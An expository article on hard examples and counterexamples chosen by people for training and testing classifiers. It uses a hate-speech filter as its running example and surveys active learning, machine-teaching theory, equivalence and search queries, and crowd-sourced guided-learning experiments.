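# Hard examples and counterexamples chosen by people for training and testing machine learning models

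## What are hard examples and counterexamples, and why would a person choose them?

A machine learning model is a program that people build by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. A hard example is a case that a given model gets wrong or is unsure about. A counterexample is a case with a known correct answer that the model gets wrong. Developers use such cases to train and test models. They can draw cases at random and check which ones the model fails on, let an algorithm pick cases, or ask people to find or write them.

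A firm might build a filter for hate speech on web pages to keep its clients' advertisements away from racist or antisemitic material. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) introduces the problem with this example. The filter is a classifier: it assigns each case, here a page, to one of a fixed set of categories, here "hateful" or "benign". The category attached to a page is its label. The filter also returns a confidence score, say from 0 (surely benign) to 1 (surely hateful), and blocks every page that scores above 0.5. Pages that score exactly 0.5 lie on the decision boundary, the line between blocked and allowed pages. An answer is confident if the score is near 0 or 1 and unsure if it is near 0.5. Pages that score 0.9 are not necessarily hateful nine times in ten.

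To build the filter, developers collect a training set of pages, pay people to label them, and run a procedure that adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The test set is a separate collection of labelled pages that the developers keep out of training so that they can count the filter's errors on new pages. If the test pages are a random sample of the pages the filter will process in use, its error rate on them is a fair estimate of its error rate in use. This is no longer true if somebody picks the test pages for their difficulty.

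A hateful page that scores 0.52 is a hard example but not a counterexample, because the filter still blocks it, though only just. A different filter might give the same page 0.98, and then the page would not be hard. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) sorted training cases by how one language model handled them, and warned that a case may fall into a different group under another model. Researchers also have no agreed definition of hardness. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) compared methods for scoring hardness and complained that methods which seem to measure the same thing actually measure different things.

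### Three reasons why a case looks hard

Suppose the filter lets through a page whose label is "hateful". There are at least three explanations, and each calls for a different repair.

The filter may make mistakes because its training data lacks examples it could learn from. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022, with a sample of 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They then ran publicly available detectors over the tweets and counted a hateful tweet as missed if it wasn't among the 1% that the best detector scored highest. Political hatred was over-represented among the misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and in two-thirds of the samples it made up a much larger share of the hatred on Twitter than of the hatred in academic datasets. Detectors did better where the datasets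 covered the groups that people attacked on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labelled examples had no significant relation to performance. Twelve samples are few for a correlation, but this is the pattern one would expect if the detectors needed examples of a particular kind rather than simply more of them.

Even a learnable gap can have different causes. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) separates rare examples, which come from a subgroup with only a few members in the dataset, from complex ones, which need a more elaborate model or more data. Other examples are impossible for a given model to learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues studied models that answer questions about pictures and found clusters of questions that the models failed to learn even when given the answers. Some asked for the word on a wall,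 others for the meaning of a symbol on a car's hood. A person who can see the wall can easily answer the first kind, but these models presumably had no good way to read text in an image.

The second explanation is that the case is ambiguous. In *HateDay*, all three of a tweet's annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most of those tweets were not hateful, so the figure overstates agreement on the hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as ambiguous if one of its three annotators had not marked it as hateful. Ambiguity was significantly more common among the misses than among hateful tweets in general. Some tweets, mostly replies, could be hateful or not depending on a conversation that the detector doesn't receive. More training on isolated tweets will not help much with these, but providing the surrounding conversation might.

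Sometimes the filter is right and the label is wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and people to check them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Wrong labels can make up a much larger share of a model's apparent errors. Suppose a filter is right on 95% of pages and 3.3% of the labels are wrong, independently of the filter's mistakes. In 1,000 pages, the filter makes 50 real errors, about 48 of them on correctly labelled pages, where they show up as errors. About 31 other pages also show up as errors because the filter is right and the label is wrong. Nearly two in five of the filter's apparent errors are therefore the annotators' mistakes. A test that keeps only a model's apparent failures will include such mistakes, which is one reason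 to treat these tests with care.

Swayamdipta and colleagues measured this concentration directly. They trained a model in $E$ passes over the data, and after each pass they recorded the probability that the model gave to a case's label. Call these probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_E$. The average over the passes,

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_E}{E},$$

is low for a case that the model keeps getting wrong. To learn what a wrong label looks like on this measure, they flipped 1% of the labels in one dataset on purpose, retrained, and fitted a simple detector to the averages. They then ran the detector on the original data and relabelled a sample by hand, without seeing the old labels. In a dataset of sentence pairs called SNLI, 76% of the cases that the detector had flagged were mislabelled or ambiguous, against 4% of the others. In WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, the figures were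 67% and 13%.

Hard cases can still be useful for training. In the same study, a model trained only on the third of WinoGrande with the lowest averages scored 87.2% on an out-of-domain test (one with cases from a different source than the training data), compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all of WinoGrande. The hard cases may have been useful because WinoGrande's labels had been carefully checked.

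Programs can separate the causes to some extent. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, start from the loss, a number that grows as a model's answer departs from the label. In controlled experiments, picking the cases with the highest loss mostly picked wrong labels. Their remedy is to train a second, smaller model on separate data and rank cases by the difference

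$$L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}_t] - L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}_{ho}],$$

where the first term is the loss of the model in training and the second is the loss of the helper. A wrong label surprises both models, so the difference is small and the case drops down the ranking. A case that the helper has learned and the main model has not rises to the top. On a million clothing images from the web, with many wrong labels, this reached a target accuracy in 18 times fewer training steps than random order. The method needs a label for every candidate, though, and it discounts unusual cases along with mislabelled ones. Seedat and colleagues argue that a rare but valid case is often one to collect more of. A person who reads the page can often tell a new slur from a slip of the annotator's hand.

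### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Suppose the filter lets through two hateful pages, one with a score of 0.45 and one with a score of 0.02. The first is a known unknown, a low-confidence error, so its score is a warning that the filter may be wrong. The second is an unknown unknown, a high-confidence error whose score gives no such warning. The difference matters because, as *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* points out, people often use a prediction's confidence to decide how far to trust it. A firm that sends every page scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer will catch the first page but won't review the second.

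*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how a model can come to be confidently wrong. Suppose someone trains a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The pictures also show whiskers and noses, but colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence, and make the same mistake on other white dogs. Because errors of this sort occur on groups of similar examples, finding one helps a person find the rest. The hate-speech filter can make such errors too. Attenberg and colleagues mention pages that express hatred of dwarves, a real but very rare category that the builders of a filter could easily leave out.

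The standard automatic method for choosing examples, active learning, is poorly suited to finding such pages. In active learning, an algorithm picks unlabelled cases for people to label. The most common form is uncertainty sampling. Developers train a first filter on a few labelled pages and run it over a large unlabelled pool. The algorithm picks the pages with scores closest to 0.5, people label them, and the developers retrain the filter and repeat the process. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994), who named uncertainty sampling, reported that it cut the number of labels needed on newswire stories by as much as 500-fold. But the hateful page scored at 0.02 would be among the last the algorithm picks, and the labelling budget will probably run out first. Attenberg and colleagues object that such strategies select exactly the cases that someone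 hunting for unknown unknowns does not want.

Active learning can still find some confident mistakes, because scores change after each round of retraining and some versions only give confident cases a lower chance of selection. If the pool contains a few grey dogs, labelling those may be enough to weaken the classifier's reliance on colour, and it then becomes less certain about the white dogs. If the pool contains only clear-cut cases, nothing prompts this change.

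The Twitter data suggest that detectors rank many hateful tweets well below the top. When Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who review the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, the moderators caught only 20–40% of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries. To catch more than 80%, they had to review at least a tenth of all tweets. These figures do not count unknown unknowns, because a low rank is not quite the same as a confident "benign".

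### What a person can do

In active learning, an algorithm chooses a page and a person only labels it. People can also play a larger part in choosing.

People can pick hard examples from an existing pool. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes a contest in which participants searched Open Images, a large public collection of photographs, for pictures that models would get wrong. Participants earned points when human raters disagreed with the average score of several models. The pictures had to be real and unaltered, so each success showed an error that a model could make on an ordinary photograph.

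People can search outside the pool, as the paid workers in *Beat the Machine* did when they submitted web addresses. This matters if the pool has the same gap as the training set, since no method of picking will find a white dog in a collection without one. People can also write a new case, which gives them the most freedom but the least assurance that anything similar exists in the world.

Lastly, they can edit an existing case. In *HateDay*, one of the harmless tweets that detectors scored as most hateful asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". If an editor removed the question and the attribution, the tweet would become hate speech in nearly the same words. The editor would then have two texts that differ mainly in whether they are hateful, which is what the filter should respond to.

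### Why not check pages at random?

A random check needs no theory of where the errors are, and given enough labelling it will turn up errors of every kind. The trouble is the base rate, the share of all cases that belong to the class of interest. Attenberg and colleagues put hateful pages at less than 0.1% of the web. Take 0.1%, and suppose that the filter is right 95% of the time on hateful pages and 95% of the time on benign ones. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its figures only come out with 95% accuracy.) A random page is then a missed hateful page with probability 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. A typical sample of that size looks like this:

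| | Hateful pages | Benign pages |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 19 | 999 |
| Filter lets through | 1 | 18,981 |
| Total | 20 | 19,980 |

So in 20,000 pages, the checkers find on average one page of the kind they were looking for and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance of finding at least one such page in 20,000 is about 63%, and to be 95% sure of finding one, they would need to read about 60,000. Skipping the pages that the filter blocks would save them only about 1,000 of the 20,000. One reader per page is also often not enough for a reliable label.

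The base rate is higher on Twitter, where Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.7% of tweets were hateful on average. At that rate, people would have to label about 2,900 random tweets, on average, to find one hateful tweet missed by the same filter, which catches 95% of them. But the study's Kenyan sample of 20,000 tweets, each labeled by three annotators, contained just 31 hateful ones, of which the filter would have missed one or two.

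A person who knows which forums to visit, or which words a group has lately started using as code, might find a missed page in minutes. So far, this argument for human choice rests on arithmetic about random checks. It leaves open whether people find better cases than a program would and, separately, whether a developer who uses those cases ends up with a better model or a better test.

Attenberg and colleagues warn that training heavily on a model's biggest mistakes can be catastrophic, just as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from all the others. They add, however, that boosting, a family of methods that gives extra weight to current errors, has gained a great deal from doing something similar. A test made up of mistakes that people searched for also can't show how often a model fails. If people find a hundred hateful pages that a filter missed, the developer can't tell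 from those pages alone whether the filter misses 5% of hateful pages or half of them.

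## How much can a well-chosen example save in theory?

If a problem is simple enough, learning theory can be used to calculate exactly how many examples a learner (the program in training) needs. Suppose that pages are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and that all pages above some threshold are hateful and all pages below it are benign. The learner knows that there is a threshold but not where it is. It has to locate the threshold to within 0.001, so that it misjudges at most one page in 1,000.

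*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses this problem to compare random examples, active learning and teaching. With random pages, the learner can only narrow the threshold down to the gap between the highest benign page and the lowest hateful page it has seen. Neighbours among $n$ random pages are about $1/n$ apart, so it needs on the order of 1,000 pages. For 95% certainty that every threshold in the gap is close enough, it needs about 3,700. An active learner can do a binary search. It requests the label of the page at 0.5, and if that page is hateful, the threshold must be lower, so it tries 0.25. Each label halves the remaining stretch, so ten labels cut it to 1/1,024. A teacher who already knows that the threshold is 0.3 needs only two examples, a benign page at 0.2995 and a hateful one at 0.3005.

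Cao and Tsang (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching*, work the same example for an error ten times smaller:

| Target error | Random examples (order of magnitude) | Active learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 13 | 2 |

In Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, active learning saves labels, but the learner still collects about as many pages as before, puts them in order and searches among them. Labels are usually the main expense, and nearly all of the saving comes from the algorithm. A perfect teacher would save only eight more labels here, which hardly justifies hiring one, so the case for using a person has to come from harder problems.

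### Teaching sets and their limits

The two pages on either side of the threshold are an example of a teaching set. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic* (2022) gives the standard definition. In a class of rules that each assign a label to every case, a set of labelled examples is a teaching set for one rule if only that rule fits all of them. The teaching dimension of a rule is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the class is the largest teaching dimension among its rules. For thresholds on a row of 1,000 pages, it is 2. On a continuous line, two examples leave a gap that the teacher can make as small as she likes but cannot close.

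A teacher can't always save this much. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) includes a simple case that amounts to a collection of 1,000 pages of which at most one is hateful. If there is a hateful page, the teacher only has to show that one. If there is none, she has to show all 1,000, because any page she leaves out might be the hateful one. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, so in the worst case even a perfect teacher saves nothing over reading every page. With infinitely many cases, there may be no finite teaching set. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) reports a class in which no rule has one, although the class's VC dimension is only 1. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination, and the number of random examples needed for an approximately correct rule grows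 with it. So random examples can be enough to get a rule nearly right even when no teacher could convey it exactly with finitely many examples.

Teaching also depends on how the learner uses the examples. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that fits a line through the origin when the true line is $y = 2x$. Ordinary least squares needs only one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. From the same example, ridge regression, a common variant that pulls its estimates toward zero, estimates a slope of 1 (with a penalty of 1). To teach it the right slope at $x = 1$, the teacher has to give the false value $y = 4$.

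The best examples need not be hard ones either. In *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018), the teacher can choose only from a pool of $n$ random examples on a line from −1 to 1, with the true threshold at 0. The learner puts its threshold midway between the highest negative and the lowest positive example. Its error is on the order of $1/n$ when it is given the whole pool, but on the order of $1/n^2$ when it is given only the two examples most nearly symmetric around 0. A pool of 1,000 contains about 250,000 pairs of one negative and one positive example, so some pair will have its midpoint extremely close to 0. That pair may well lie near −0.7 and 0.7, where both examples are easy. This works only because the learner takes the midpoint. A learner that chose another threshold between the two examples could be off by almost 0.7.

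These results assume an optimal teacher, and Zhu and colleagues admit that a human may fall short. They suggest that the program could show people what a good teaching set looks like. For instance, it could explain that someone who wants to teach a threshold of 0.3 could show a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) worked with real teachers.

### Learning from counterexamples

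In practice, people more often react to an existing model than plan a training set from scratch. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, formalised this as the equivalence query. The learner proposes a rule, and the teacher either accepts it as exactly right or returns a counterexample. In Angluin's poker example, the learner has to find out when one hand beats another, and it proposes that the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can refute this with a first hand that has a pair of twos and loses to a pair of jacks.

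Angluin requires the learner to succeed no matter which counterexamples it receives, and these can be nearly worthless. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 pages is hateful and the learner proposes page A. An unhelpful teacher replies that A is benign. This counterexample is valid but rules out only one page, and the teacher can continue like this for 1,023 rounds. If the learner may propose rules from outside the class, it can protect itself by labeling each page the way most of the remaining possible rules do. Any counterexample then shows that the majority was wrong about a page and eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so 1,024 rules last at most ten rounds. Here one round is enough, because the majority vote labels every page benign and the only possible counterexample is the hateful page.

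Real learners often can't propose any rule they like. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) consider models that developers deploy, expose to users and update from time to time, usually by adjusting the parameters of a fixed architecture. They therefore keep the learner inside its class and make the teacher less hostile. If the learner proposes page A and the hateful page is B, the proposal is wrong only on A and B, so a random counterexample is B half of the time. The learner then needs about two counterexamples on average, instead of 1,023.

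Braverman and colleagues extend this result to every teacher whose choice is symmetric, meaning that it would stay the same if the learner's proposal and the true rule were swapped. The proof uses the fact that when two rules disagree about a page, at most one of them agrees with the majority of the remaining rules. Because a symmetric teacher treats the two rules alike, a learner that randomizes its proposals in the right way has at least an even chance that the true rule is in the minority, in which case the counterexample eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. A refined version of this argument shows that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when it predicts cases one at a time. This dimension is 1 in the example with the single hateful page.

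People usually report one kind of error more than the other, and the same example suggests that this can help or hurt. If a firm hears only from the owners of wrongly blocked pages, it learns that A is benign, then that the next page is benign, and so on, as with the unhelpful teacher. If it hears from readers who find hateful pages that the filter missed, it needs only one report to get the answer.

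The number of rounds also depends on whether people give the right answer or only object to the wrong one. With two labels there is no difference, because if "benign" is wrong then "hateful" is right. Braverman and colleagues show that with $k$ possible labels, only objecting can multiply the number of rounds by about $k \log k$. A user who flags a language model's response without correcting it gives this weaker kind of feedback.

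An algorithm that needs few rounds may still be impractical, because choosing the next proposal may take too much computation. In *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, Angluin (1990) proved that for several natural classes, including context-free grammars, no algorithm that uses only equivalence queries can find the exact rule in polynomial time.

### Why one hateful page can be worth a thousand labels

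Now suppose the hateful pages fill an interval somewhere on the line, with benign pages on both sides. Dasgupta shows why active learning struggles here. Cut the line into 1,000 slices, each with 0.1% of the pages, and suppose the hateful pages fill one slice. To do better than calling everything benign, a learner has to find that slice. Binary search doesn't help, because a benign page doesn't show whether the interval is to its left or to its right. Each label rules out only one slice, so the learner needs about 500 labels on average and about 1,000 in the worst case. In general, the number is on the order of $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the target error.

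Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, point out that the problem becomes much easier once somebody supplies a hateful page. If that page is at 0.62, one end of the interval must lie to its left and the other to its right, and the learner can find each by binary search. This takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ labels, or about 20 for an error of 0.001. An error of one in a million would take about 40 labels with a hateful page to start from and up to a million without one.

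The number of labels that page saves depends on how rare hateful pages are. By Dasgupta's analysis, a learner that labels random pages finds its first hateful one after about 10 labels if the interval covers 10% of the line and after about 100 if it covers 1%. It can then do its binary searches as before. A person who finds the first page saves the learner those initial labels, and for any given interval this saving doesn't grow as the target error shrinks. The argument for human search is therefore strongest for very rare classes, such as hateful pages on the web.

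Some counterexamples help much less. Suppose that the filter blocks the pages between 0.20 and 0.30, while the hateful ones are really between 0.70 and 0.80. Someone correctly reports that the page at exactly 0.20 is benign. The learner can fit this report by moving the left end of its interval to 0.2001, without learning anything about any other page. A report that the page at 0.75 is hateful would have shown the learner where to look for the hateful pages. The teacher's two examples in the threshold problem were right at the true boundary and together fixed its position, whereas the page at 0.20 is at the boundary of the filter's mistaken interval.

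### LABEL, SEARCH and the LARCH algorithm

To rule out such useless counterexamples, Beygelzimer and colleagues define them against many rules at once. The version space is the set of rules that the learner still considers possible. Their theory has two oracles, which are idealised sources of correct answers. LABEL takes a page and returns its label, as in ordinary active learning. SEARCH takes a version space $V$ and returns a page $x$ with its correct label $h^*(x)$, such that

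$$h(x) \neq h^*(x) \quad \text{for every rule } h \text{ in } V.$$

If no such page exists, SEARCH reports that. A page near an uncertain boundary can't qualify, because some of the remaining rules put it inside the interval and others put it outside, so at least one of them is right about it.

Their basic algorithm, LARCH, combines the two oracles. It works through classes of increasing complexity. In the interval problem, $H_0$ contains only the rule that everything is benign, $H_1$ adds the single intervals, $H_2$ adds combinations of two intervals, and so on. The best classifier first appears in class $k^*$. LARCH doesn't know $k^*$ and proceeds as follows:

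1. Start with $k = 0$, no labelled examples and an error tolerance of 1.
2. Call SEARCH on the rules in $H_k$ that fit all the examples so far.
3. If SEARCH returns a counterexample, add it to the examples and raise $k$ to the lowest level at which some rule fits them all.
4. If SEARCH finds nothing, check the tolerance. If it is at most $\epsilon$, stop and return any of the remaining rules. Otherwise halve it.
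5. Draw random pages and call LABEL on those about which the remaining rules disagree, until the rules that are left make few enough errors on such pages to meet the tolerance. Return to step 2.

Suppose there are three separate groups of hateful pages. The first call to SEARCH must return a hateful page, because the only rule being considered classifies every page as benign. LARCH then considers all single intervals that contain this page. One of them covers the entire line, so a page from another hateful group is not yet a counterexample to all of them. LABEL gradually finds benign pages around the first group. Once these rule out every interval that reaches the second group, a page from that group is a counterexample to all the remaining intervals, and LARCH moves on to combinations of two intervals.

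Every pass through the loop either raises $k$ or halves the tolerance. Since $k$ never exceeds $k^*$, the number of calls to SEARCH is at most

$$k^* + \log_2(1/\epsilon),$$

which is about 13 for three intervals and an error of 0.001.

The bound on calls to LABEL is much looser. For $k^*$ intervals, it grows as $(k^*)^3 \log(1/\epsilon) + (k^*)^2 \log^3(1/\epsilon)$, with further factors left out. For three intervals and an error of 0.001, this comes to about 9,200 with logarithms to base 2, which is more than the 1,000 labels needed to find one tiny interval without any search. An improved algorithm, SEABEL, removes a factor of roughly $k^*$ and some of the logarithms, which reduces the figure to about 900. Neither figure is a forecast, since plain binary search would find all six ends in about 60 labels if it started with a page from each group and benign pages between them. The theorem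 establishes that the number of labels grows with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$ instead of with $1/\epsilon$, and the difference becomes very large for small errors.

The advantage extends beyond intervals. Bressan, Lattanzi and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning of Classifiers with Label and Seed Queries*, study classes of points separated by a clear margin in $m$-dimensional space. Their SEED query asks for any member of a given class within a given set, such as a picture of a car. Two SEED queries can replace an equivalence query. If a rule sorts pages into hateful and benign, one query asks for a hateful page among those the rule labels benign, and the other asks for a benign page among those it labels hateful. For a million points in ten dimensions, with a gap between the classes of a tenth of their width, labels alone can require about 49,000 queries in the worst case, ignoring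 constant factors. The algorithm that combines both query types uses about 2,000 labels and fewer than 70 SEED queries. SEED queries alone would also suffice in principle, but the known general method for that takes too much computation.

### Which assumptions might a real person break?

SEARCH finds a counterexample whenever one exists. No real person can guarantee this, and LARCH relies on the guarantee most when the answer is "none". Suppose that each of the three hateful groups makes up 1% of pages and the searcher never thinks of the third. LARCH then returns a filter whose error is supposedly guaranteed to be at most 0.1% but is actually about 1%. Its own label requests won't uncover these unknown unknowns, because it requests labels only where the remaining rules disagree, and they all classify the third group as benign.

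Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a domain expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and proposed testing the rule on random cases instead. But being 95% sure that the error is below 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 random pages and finding no mistakes, which cancels most of the saving. A person's search for counterexamples can still speed up training a great deal, even though it doesn't certify the result.

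SEARCH also labels its counterexample as the best classifier would. Beygelzimer and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the searcher chooses what to report. An editor who notices unmistakable hate speech that got past the filter is unlikely to be wrong about it. This seems right for an editor who reports only clear cases, but it is less convincing for someone whose task is to make the filter fail, because ambiguous pages are an easy way to do that. A single wrong label could do considerable damage, because it makes basic LARCH discard the correct rule and look for a more complicated one that fits the mistake. Some versions of the algorithm tolerate errors from LABEL, but they still require SEARCH to agree with the best classifier every time.

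People also normally see one model rather than a version space. Software could in principle check whether all remaining rules get a suggested page wrong, but for large models nobody keeps a list of the remaining rules. The contest that Aroyo and Paritosh ran, in which participants scored against the average of several models, comes a little closer to this check. A confident error by a single model is perhaps the nearest everyday substitute, though one model's confidence is weak evidence that every other plausible model would make the same mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues leave open whether an efficient, general-purpose algorithm can deliver the benefits of SEARCH.

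If one search costs as much as $\tau$ labels, another of their algorithms limits the total cost by calling SEARCH only after it has bought $\tau$ labels or reached a limit on the size of its data set. If the best remaining rule is clearly too inaccurate before then, the algorithm moves on to a more complex class without waiting for a counterexample. Its total cost is at most $2(n + k^*\tau)$, where $n$ is their bound on the number of labels needed. The interval problem gives a simpler rule of thumb, which is that a search is worthwhile if it costs less than the random labels it replaces. Finding the first page of a group that makes up 0.1% of the web takes about 1,000 random labels, so a search that costs as much as 100 labels saves money. If the group makes up 10% of the web, about 10 random labels are enough, and the same search costs more than it saves.

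The searches that find nothing may well take the most time. In the example, about ten of the 13 calls return nothing. A person looking for a hateful page can stop when she finds one, but if there is none, she can't easily tell when she has looked long enough.

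## Do people pick better training examples than an algorithm does?

In theory, a person's search for examples is worthwhile if it takes less work than the labeling it replaces. Several experiments have tested this by comparing people with active learning, but they gave people different tasks. Some asked them to find members of a rare class, others to click on points in a picture of the data, and others to teach a rule they already knew. The results also depend on how good the competing algorithm was, and one experiment used a simulated person.

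### Searching for a rare class

Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, gave the name "guided learning" to training in which people look for examples of a requested kind instead of labelling the ones an algorithm selects. They were building filters for AdSafe Media, a company that kept advertisements off objectionable pages. For some categories, as few as one page in ten million was objectionable.

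Their experiments used six collections of text with milder imbalances. Two came from the company. One had 35,000 web pages, about one in 20 with adult content, and the other had 55,000 pages, about one in 150 showing guns, bombs or the like. Three came from the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites sorted by topic, and had science, news or games as the rare topic. The last contained messages from internet discussion groups, about one in 80 of them on science.

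On each collection, Attenberg and Provost trained the same simple classifier with examples from four sources: random choice, uncertainty sampling, a committee method and guided learning. The committee method trained several models and picked cases they disagreed on, giving extra weight to cases that might belong to the rare class. Guided learning supplied equal numbers of rare and common examples, with no attempt to make any of them difficult. The researchers scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of the rare class above a random member of the common one, so guessing scores 0.5.

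Guided learning did much better than the other methods. On the discussion-group messages, it reached an AUC in the high 0.90s with far fewer examples than the others needed. Its score on the news pages later fell gradually, but by then it had used up the rare pages and was adding only common ones.

Attenberg and Provost also found why uncertainty sampling stalled on the discussion-group messages. Its score rose quickly, then stayed flat for many rounds. During those rounds, some groups of science messages were among the messages the classifier misclassified most confidently. Uncertainty sampling didn't select these unknown unknowns until it had worked through the doubtful cases, and the score rose again only then. The committee method mostly had the same problem, because all of its models missed those groups too.

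The gap widened as the class became rarer. Attenberg and Provost removed science pages from one collection until there were 10,000 other pages for each science page. At that ratio, labeling 10,000 random pages turns up one science page on average. Neither random choice nor uncertainty sampling reliably found any, and the classifiers trained on the pages they selected did worse than guessing.

However, the searcher in these experiments was simulated. Attenberg and Provost already had all the labels, so they used a program that drew at random from the rare pages. Every rare page was equally likely to turn up, and the five-hundredth was as easy to find as the first. A person with a search engine will probably find the most prominent pages first and the odd ones late or never. Attenberg and Provost think this bias could help or hurt, since the first pages a search engine returns might also be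 the most instructive. They had seen a similar problem with keyword filters, which can raise the share of objectionable pages before anyone labels them. Such filters favour certain subtypes, and if the test pages have passed through the same filter, the test doesn't reveal that other subtypes are underrepresented.

In the simulation, the searcher returned typical members of the rare class. These improved the classifier more than examples an algorithm had picked for their difficulty, so for a class this rare, finding any members matters more than finding the hard ones.

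### What does a found example cost?

Attenberg and Provost repeated the comparison with the price of a search ranging from half the price of a label to 16 times that price. On the discussion-group messages, guided learning and uncertainty sampling gave about equal value for money when one search cost as much as eight labels. That is much lower than the rule of thumb from the interval problem would suggest, since labeling at random takes about 80 labels to find one science message. One reason is that uncertainty sampling does better than random labeling once it has a few science messages to learn from. Another is that the simulated searcher paid the full search price for common messages, which anyone can get almost for free by taking a message at random. Dropping those paid searches would halve the cost of guided learning.

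In practice, finding a rare page cost much less than eight labels. Attenberg and Provost paid crowd workers, who do small tasks online, for both pages and labels, and report that several hundred rare pages cost about twice as much each as a label. They add that finding a page can even cost less than labeling one. Finding blatant hate speech may take less time than reading a borderline page carefully enough to be sure about it.

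Lin, Mausam and Weld, in *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries*, worked with prices of $0.03 for a label and $0.15 for a found example, which they set so that both jobs paid about the same per hour. If a share $p$ of the cases is positive, meaning that it belongs to the rare class, then random labelling costs $0.03/p$ dollars per positive. The two methods cost the same when

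$$\frac{0.03}{p} = 0.15, \quad \text{that is, when } p = 0.2.$$

| Share of positives | Cost of one positive by random labelling | Cost by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.06 | $0.15 |
| 20% | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| 2% | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| 0.1% | $30.00 | $0.15 |

Searching is therefore a cheaper way to find positives than labeling only if fewer than one in five of the cases people label are positive. At 2%, searching yields ten times as many positives per dollar. Active learning can raise the share of positives by choosing which cases people label. If a partly trained classifier selects cases of which 30% are positive, each positive costs $0.10, and labeling is cheaper than searching however rare the class is in the whole pool.

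Lin and colleagues also replaced the simulated searcher with crowd workers, whom they paid to find headlines on the web, 1,000 for each of four topics (entertainment, business, health, and science and technology). They trained each classifier to recognise one topic. The test headlines came from an existing collection of about 423,000, so the classifiers had to handle differences between those headlines and the ones the workers found. Each method had a budget of $100, and the number of off-topic headlines for each on-topic one ranged from 1 to 999.

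Uncertainty sampling did well when the topic was common but learned nothing when it was rarest, while guided learning did well only when the topic was rare. The examples crowd workers found were therefore representative enough to beat uncertainty sampling where the simulation predicted they would. This is reassuring, but health headlines are easy to find by searching. Disguised hate speech is presumably harder to find, and people searching for it may keep returning to the kinds they already know.

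In another experiment, Lin and colleagues paid people to write difficult examples, and this was never worth the money. The task was to recognise sentences that express a given relation, such as where somebody died. Workers received a positive sentence and changed it as little as possible to make it negative. For example, a good edit of "He died yesterday in Prague" was "He did not die yesterday". To keep the edits varied, the task page barred words that workers had already used too often. Each edited sentence cost $0.10. The alternative was to take a random sentence and assume it was negative, which is free and usually correct if the relation is rare.

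A pair of one positive and one negative sentence costs $0.25 if the negative is a near miss, and $0.15 if it is a free negative, meaning a sentence the program assumes is negative. The same budget therefore buys two-thirds more pairs with free negatives. Lin and colleagues tested five relations, with 1, 9 or 99 negative sentences for every positive one. Random labelling was far better than either approach when positives were common, while positives found by people and paired with free negatives were best when positives were rare. Near misses were never the best at any ratio. They could beat free negatives when positives were common, but only because many of the assumed negatives were then actually positive. The test used ordinary sentences, so it did not specifically reward classifiers for distinguishing near misses from true positives. A developer who expects people to disguise their hate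 speech might value near-miss edits more highly.

### Picking from a picture of the data

People can also choose from the same pool as the algorithm if they can see what is in it. In visual-interactive labelling, a program draws the whole pool on a screen and people pick the cases to label. In *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, Bernard, Hutter and colleagues compared 16 people using this method with 16 active-learning strategies for training classifiers of handwritten digits. The participants had expertise in data analysis or visualisation. They saw each image as a cross on a map, with similar images close together. When a participant clicked on a cross, the program revealed the image, filled in the correct label and retrained the classifiers. Three of the four versions of the map also showed which digit the classifiers currently assigned to each image.

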